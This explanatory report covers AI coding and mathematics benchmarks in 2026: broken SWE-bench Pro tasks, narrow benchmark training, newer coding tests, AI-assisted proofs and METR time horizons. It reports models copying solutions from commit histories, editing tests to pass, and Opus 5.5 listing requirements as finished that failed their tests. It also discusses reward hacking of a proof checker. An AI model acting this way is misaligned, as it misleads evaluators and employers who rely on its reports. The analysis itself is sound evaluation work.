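OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then had to withdraw that recommendation as well. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, some of them private, and the tasks are longer than those in Verified. On the 731 public tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents that could run the tests and read the code judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so they may have missed other broken ones.

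The top score of 80.3% is suspiciously high if 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% by the lower count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the higher count. At least 8 to 14 points of the top score must therefore have come from tasks that the reviewers considered broken.

Some of those passes came from tests so weak that an incomplete fix could get through. The reviewers counted tasks with such tests as broken, and the engineers put them at 9.4% of the benchmark, the agent-assisted review at 4.1%. Other passes probably came from memorisation. Ganhotra quotes a note that OpenAI attached to GPT-5.5's Pro score in April 2026, acknowledging that labs had seen evidence of it. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of every change. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular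 AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for this reason. Epoch AI deletes the later part of the commit history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, compared with OpenAI's 30%. The audit counted only tasks that were too ambiguous or whose tests were too narrow, so the difference may be partly due to how each defined unsolvable.

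Berndt and colleagues found that Anthropic still included SWE-bench Pro in its October 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, while the reports on GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon left it out. All three reports used DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch. No project has merged a solution to any of these tasks, and DeepSWE's makers wrote the tests from the task descriptions instead of taking them from an existing fix.

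DeepSWE provides better evidence than either version of SWE-bench on whether coding ability extends to new problems. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, four models, each from a different developer, had scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on it by early October 2026. No solutions existed for the models to remember, but they may still have known the projects well, and their developers may have trained them on similar tasks.

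### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers would merge

DeepSWE still grades a patch by running it, which leaves out much of what a project's maintainers care about. In the METR study, maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed. If the same were true of DeepSWE, then as a rough estimate, a model that scored 70% would produce a patch that maintainers would merge without changes for 35% of the tasks.

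Some makers of newer benchmarks have tried to mark code by maintainers' standards. FrontierCode, which Berndt and colleagues examined, has 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects. Its criteria include test quality and whether a change stays within its scope, and a model that fails any essential criterion gets zero. *sudo L7* (2026) uses the standards for a very senior engineer, so an agent can write working code and still fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating what it did. More than half of the required criteria concern something other than whether the code works, and the strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

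### What training on SWE-bench tasks improves

Developers could have raised SWE-bench scores by making their models better at programming in general or better at SWE-bench specifically. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), mostly from the software company JetBrains, tried to distinguish the two in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They took seven publicly available models that other groups had trained on recordings of agents fixing issues, and compared each with the model it started from.

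The comparison used new tasks from Django, the source of 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that had improved at programming in general should also do better on other work in the same code. In some tasks, the team removed the body of a method (a function that belongs to an object) and had the model write it from the method's description. In others, the model had to complete the second half of a method, or find and repair a method that the team had damaged. The team marked the answers using Django's own tests. It also used recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming exercises.

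The results for the five larger models, in percentage points gained or lost, were as follows.

| Model after training | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
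| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

DeepSWE-Preview is a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. Across all seven models and the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons, and no model improved on all four tests.

The changes are more consistent than that total suggests. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing a method from its description, and six got worse at completing methods and at repairing them. With 359 methods in the test, the sampling error on a single score is about 2.5 points, so no single gain in writing means much by itself. The losses in repair are more surprising, because the models had been trained to repair code.

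The test format may partly explain the losses. The models had learned to fix bugs over many steps, with tools for searching the code and running tests, but here they had to answer in one go without tools. Shibaev and colleagues found that only two of the seven models sometimes failed to follow the instructions, so badly formatted answers don't explain most of the losses. A model could still have become a better agent without getting better at answering in one go.

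The team then trained two models on one kind of Django task at a time. Each improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on, but the gains mostly failed to carry over to the other tasks, where scores rose in 5 comparisons and fell in 13. This test avoids the problem of tools because the single-reply format stayed the same throughout.

All these models are small by current standards, and each was further trained on a narrow set of tasks. Leading developers train on a far wider range, so the study doesn't show that their models' gains are equally narrow. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger general models do better than weaker ones on most coding tasks. Their results are a reason to distrust a high SWE-bench score when it is the only evidence of a model's ability, particularly if its developers trained it for that test.

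### Tests closer to real work

Several groups responded to these problems in late 2026 with tests closer to a programmer's job. Vrdoljak and colleagues at Toptal, which runs a network of freelance experts, built ExpertCrowd-SWE by having experienced engineers write 100 requests for changes to projects they knew well. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines of code. None of the solutions is public, and the team keeps 76 of the tasks private.

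ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. The engineer who wrote a task divides the marks among about ten criteria and can also cap the score of patches that fail a condition a maintainer would insist on. For example, if the cap is 0.60, a patch that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails such a condition gets 0.60. On 14 of the tasks, some violations, such as editing the project's own tests to make them pass, reduce the score to zero.

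Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5%. Each model attempted every task five times. Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, a pass@5 of 47%, but on all five attempts for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts for 15, which makes it the better choice for someone who needs a single attempt to be right.

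Toptal selected the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current leading models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would succeed with an average request, but the selection makes it easier to tell models apart. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was within a point of the leaders on DeepSWE but got 32.5% on Toptal's tasks, less than half of Opus 5.5's score. The comparison is not clean, because the scaffolds and marking also differ, but a model's standing on one set of original tasks evidently doesn't always carry over to another.

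Open-source projects may not be typical of the code companies write for themselves. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks in private code licensed from other businesses. In one task, an agent has to repair a billing system that sends invoices without tax. Some customers are exempt, some businesses set their own rate, and others rely on an outside tax service. The request sets out these rules, but the agent has to work out from the code and connected services how to implement them. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%.

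Real-SWE has ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each model eight times on each task, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make the tasks more representative. Consistently solving one more task would raise a model's score by ten points, twice the gap between the top two models. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE but lost to it by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, though each model used its own developer's scaffold on Real-SWE. Specific Labs is a commercial company and chose the code itself. It says it selected businesses with many users and strong engineering teams, and does not mention selecting tasks that models fail.

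In both of these tests the agent starts with a written request, whereas employees often have to find out what the request should have been. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each played by a language model with its own responsibilities and limited knowledge. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent gets a briefing of about 200 words and has eight hours. It can consult a project board, old chats and documents, some of which conflict, and on average it has to get information from six colleagues. Then it writes the code, tests it and reports what it has done.

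There are 101 assignments, each in a different open-source project. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines on average. An assignment counts as complete only if every hidden test passes.

| Test | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Fully successful, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-SWE | 10 | Private company code | 38.8% of runs (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | New requests for open-source projects, selected for difficulty | 26.6% of runs (Claude Opus 5.5) |
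| SWE-CoWork | 101 | Large assignments in a simulated company | 7.9% of assignments (GPT-6 Astra) |

In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour and completed 8 assignments. Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. The paper's abstract doesn't mention selecting assignments for difficulty, but all-or-nothing marking makes assignments this large hard to complete. If each assignment had ten independent parts, an agent that got each part right 79% of the time would complete only about 9% of assignments. A human programmer's first version of such a large change might well fail some hidden test too.

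Poor communication does not fully explain the low completion rate. Given all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed the same number of assignments. Results were similar on *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which divides the information and permissions needed for ordinary SWE-bench issues among several people, each with an agent. The best team solved 35.2% of the scenarios. Of the runs in which teams of leading models followed the whole required procedure, 63% to 81% still produced a patch that failed the tests.

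Xuan et al. looked most closely at Opus 5.5. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it lost track of unanswered questions. In 153 of the 450 cases in which a colleague told it to wait, it never asked again. It also failed to meet some requirements it knew about. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that Opus 5.5 already knew.

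Its reports on its own work were also unreliable. Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A language model played the agent's colleagues, and human colleagues might have volunteered more information or chased the agent for an answer. But an employer who relied on the agent's report would still have to check nearly all of the work, because the list didn't show which requirements were actually finished.

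## Contests and open problems in mathematics and programming

Software employees often have to work out what their task is. A contest problem states everything needed to solve it, and so, in a sense, does a famous conjecture, although nobody knows the answer. Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for exam-style skill carrying over to new discoveries, and it provides the strongest example so far. In 2022 the best AI system for programming contests finished in the middle of the rankings. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

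### From mid-table to gold medals

| Contest | System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten contests on the site Codeforces, 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaCode | On average, in the top 54.3% of entrants | At most ten submissions per problem |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points, silver | People translated the problems into formal language; some solutions took up to three days |
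| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model; Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points each, gold | Ordinary language, two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 | OpenAI system | Sixth when ranked against 330 students, gold | Students' time limit and 50 submissions per problem |
| ICPC World Finals (university programming teams), 2025 | OpenAI system; Gemini Deep Think | 12 and 10 of 12 problems | Five hours; the best human team solved 11 |

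AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement, and chose its ten submissions from the rest.

The 2024 olympiad system relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Participants in a discussion on the Lean community's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) recalled that in 2024 this had been the only way for an AI system to do well at the olympiad. A year later OpenAI got its 35 points with a general-purpose reasoning model that wrote proofs in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one of the company's researchers as saying that the model thought for hours, while the earlier o1 had thought for seconds.

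Google's and OpenAI's models each solved the first five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and failed the last, while five students got full marks. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that fewer than 9% of contestants reach the gold standard in a typical year. The olympiad's markers graded Google's answers. OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its answers and announced the result before the date the organisers had requested.

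A gold medal probably means less for a model than for a student. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which reviews a model of the time, describes similar contest problems as requiring moderate knowledge and a lot of diligence, and notes that the time limit is especially hard on people. A model can try many approaches in the same few hours, and the companies did not publish how much computation they had used. Contest setters also know that each problem has a solution a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, while researchers have no such assurance about open problems.

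### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark meant to be closer to research. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, and kept nearly all of them unpublished. Each answer is a hard-to-guess number or other mathematical object that a program can check. The leading models then solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on the three easier of the benchmark's four tiers. OpenAI had paid for most of the problems and had access to them, a reason for caution about its scores in particular.

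Problems with known numerical answers don't test whether a model can solve something new, and a model can reach the right number without a valid proof. The newer FrontierMath Erdős avoids both limitations by using problems from a website that lists Paul Erdős's open questions and requiring solutions in Lean. Epoch AI warns that formalising a proof is essentially a separate project, because a model might find a proof and still be unable to write it in Lean. A low score could therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

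### The unit distance problem

One of the questions on that website was solved in May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Suppose the n points form a square grid with a spacing of one unit. Each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair contains two points, so there are about 2n pairs at that distance. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, a point has neighbours at distance 1 five steps away along each axis, and also three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours and about 6n pairs. Even finer grids with well-chosen spacings give more.

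Erdős showed that the number of pairs in grids like these grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the maximum number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Even a tiny δ is enough, because n^δ eventually overtakes the advantage of any of Erdős's grids. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

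The proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. The model found a new construction and identified an existing piece of advanced mathematics that would make it work. A mathematician who did the same would get credit for originality, even though the question was 80 years old and the theorem was someone else's.

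In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable settled most of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a formula stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another formula of the same kind can always undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check it by working out the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

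### About 4,000 problems and 372 results

Single discoveries like these are weak evidence of reliability, because a company can publish its successes without reporting its failures. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many others it had tried.

In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

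The success rate is then 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%, but that includes partial progress. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and special cases were solved in another 27%. About 234 problems were therefore fully solved, or 5.9% of those attempted.

Of the three withdrawn manuscripts, one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Even if each had been the only result on its problem, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. They were writing four days after the release, when few people could have read much of it.

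A 9% success rate would be a serious problem for a human mathematician, who, at two years per problem, could attempt 20 in a 40-year career and would make progress on about two. For a model, failures are cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

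| | Number | Attempts for each | Cost of each, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with any progress | 372 | about 11 | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 | about 17 | $1,700 to $17,000 |

The failed attempts may have run for longer than the successful ones, and these figures leave out the cost of developing the model. Even so, the figures would have to be far too low for a solution to cost more than a year of a mathematician's salary. Some other results have cost more. Leech and colleagues note that three hours of computation is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

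Extra attempts at a proof help only if someone can pick out the correct one, as with pass@k in coding. If the model had produced a convincing but wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,630 problems it did not solve, and an expert needed one day to find each mistake, finding them all would have taken about 15 years of expert work.

Lean does this sorting for the proofs it covers. Tao said in a talk, quoted in February by lean-lang.org (2026), that formal verification makes scaling, AI and broad participation "a net win". But Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so about 216 still depended on human readers or other AI systems. OpenAI has said it will add more Lean proofs.

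A person must also check that a Lean proof proves the intended statement, because a correct proof of the wrong statement does not solve the original problem. This was manageable for the ten August results because, as noze points out, a reader had to compare twelve formal statements with the original problems instead of checking 249 pages of argument. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems.

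The 9% figure also depends heavily on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. For the August results, a Mastodon user called theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would make the success rate 2%. The rumour is weak evidence, and the model may have changed between announcements. Still, a company could change its success rate a lot by choosing easier or harder problems, so 9% shouldn't be read as the chance that a model will solve a problem of a mathematician's choosing.

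### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss than these other results, because people had named it in advance. Sceptics could say of the others that AI had solved famous problems that happened to suit it, since some of the thousands of open problems will be easier than they look. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the challenge most often named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

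Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that prime numbers become sparser as numbers get larger, but irregularly, and that Riemann connected this pattern to the zeta function. The hypothesis concerns where this function equals zero. It means that a known smooth formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes up to one million, and the true number is 78,498. The error of 130 is well below the square root of one million, which is 1,000. Nobody had been able to prove that the error stays within this limit for every x.

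On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a 17-million-line proof that he and Claude had written in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

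- The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis. People had written it before there was any proof to fit it to, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
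- Every step is valid. Several programs, by different people and in different programming languages, checked an exported copy of the proof.

The last check guards against a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might instead look for a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that some people in the Lean community began to worry about this in 2026, as AI-written proofs became longer and models became very good at finding bugs. Breitner had not seen an agent try it without being asked, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof. Another checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

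Claude's share of the discovery is harder to establish, and the main evidence is Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge chose the problem, planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example. In the 20th century, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in a different number system, using a trick that counts the same zero many times. The trick has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates it by repeatedly applying an operation called a theta lift. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish his colleagues.

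Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has an interest in its reputation, but he also gave away credit he could have claimed. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November. Most of the October manuscripts needed only a prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can do on its own, while the Riemann proof is better evidence of how hard a problem a model can help solve with an expert guiding it.

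### Choosing problems and building theories

Open-ended work lacks a complete specification and a quick, reliable check. By that definition, proving the Riemann hypothesis was open-ended in its method but not in its goal. Mathlib contained the exact statement by 2025, and software could test any proposed proof. But nobody could specify the route to a proof in advance, and finding one required inventing many intermediate steps.

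These results are still strong evidence for the narrower claims about generalisation. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, although it can draw on every related idea in print. The same general-purpose approach won contest medals in 2025 and, a year later, produced theorems that mathematicians wanted. It carried over less well to theoretical physics, where the agents that Ansari and colleagues tried had not fully solved any open problem by September 2026.

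Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters that people, or companies, chose the problems. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) rejected that objection and imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy complaining that nobody had asked Ramanujan for his identities, though he thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

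Aaronson uses the comparison with Ramanujan to defend the value of unrequested theorems, but Ramanujan also chose what to work on. The October release did not test whether a model can choose its own problems, because OpenAI supplied the list. A model that can fully solve about one problem in 17 may or may not be able to propose a conjecture worth proving, and mathematicians usually judge a new conjecture by what others make of it over years.

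However, models could change which problems people choose by making failure less of a loss. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly any mathematicians were working on the Riemann hypothesis. A decade on a problem that may be hopeless is a large part of a mathematician's career, but a model's failed attempt is only one more run, so people can now try questions that they would once have been unwise to attempt.

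In his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians who mainly aim to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that the theorems in a theory are true, but not that its definitions are the right ones or that it explains anything.

A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis must arguably have built some theory along the way, since generations of mathematicians had failed with the existing tools. Alpöge's account gives this some support, as he describes new ideas and far more mathematics in the argument than he had expected. The case against is that people cannot yet read the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose passed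 250,000 pages before he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

For many mathematicians this is a serious defect even in a correct proof. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had made people uneasy because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted that it was true. Aaronson gives a practical reason to value understanding. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some useful. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only for people unwilling to leave the understanding to AI as well.

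Alpöge guesses that people will soon simplify the proof enormously. If a shorter proof contains concepts that other mathematicians adopt for their own problems, that will be evidence of theory building that a count of solved problems cannot provide.

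## How long a task AI can finish, measured by METR's time horizon

A 72% score on one coding benchmark is hard to compare with a 27% score on another, because each depends on how difficult the tasks are. In March 2025 METR proposed a common scale, the time a task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When it announced the results, METR said it chose length because agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many together.

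The resulting chart became one of the most widely shared in AI. People often post it to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of office workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, but that goes well beyond what METR measured.

### From human times to a horizon

METR works out a model's horizon in four steps.

1. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. Attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, not two and a half.
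2. It runs the model on the same task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail.
3. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other.
4. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, including looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

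The curve has two adjustable numbers for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls each time t doubles.

Suppose h is 12 hours and s is 0.6. On a 12-hour task the right-hand side is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The task therefore has to be 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than 12 hours, so the 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours. The same curve gives the model a 35% chance on a 24-hour task.

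The slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, matters to anyone who needs reliability. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success but only a little over one hour for 80%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

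### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out.

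The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be far from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again after a failure would therefore help with only some tasks.

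An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a person's full day of work, or any particular share of jobs. METR's test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that a program can't grade.

Even on software tasks, METR compares AI agents with people who, like a new employee or a freelancer, had little or no knowledge of the project beforehand. The people it timed got the same instructions as the agents. If someone who knows a program can fix it in two hours and a capable outsider needs eight, METR counts the fix as an eight-hour task. In a January 2026 list of limitations, METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the people it hired.

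### From minutes to a working week

In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR estimated that GPT-3, from 2020, had a horizon of about nine seconds.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon over the whole period stayed at 196 days. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days with the old task set to 131 days with the new one. For models since 2024, it was 89 days.

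| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

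In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The rows above Opus 4.6 predate this correction.

Some of the apparent speed-up between the two versions came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 131-day figure is just inside the old figure's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days.

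By the time of Opus 4.6, METR was running out of tasks that models failed. METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. No task took longer than 30 hours, so the data gave little evidence of where the model would start to fail, and the upper end of the interval around its estimated time horizon reached 66 hours. The lower end is more informative because it is based on tasks the model completed.

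In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR considered the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

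*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the time horizon measure that METR published on 20 November 2026. The new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

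Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, sevenfold at 4.3 months and tenfold at 3.6 months. Because the tasks have changed, it is risky to compare November's horizon of a working week directly with February's 12 hours. The previous change of tasks moved GPT-5's horizon by half, even though the model was the same. But horizons grow fast on both versions, with no sign of a slowdown.

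### How much the longest horizons depend on estimates

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them. It used estimates for the rest because nobody had finished them, and in some cases nobody had tried. The lengths of the longest tasks, which mostly determine the newest models' horizons, are therefore largely expert judgements.

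In March 2026 METR checked the task lengths by comparing repeated attempts at the same task and comparing estimates with later measurements. It found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For estimates, 80% fall within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four.

Errors in estimating task length don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be in that group if its length was overestimated. The estimates for the group are therefore probably too high on average, and models that solve those tasks get too much credit. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

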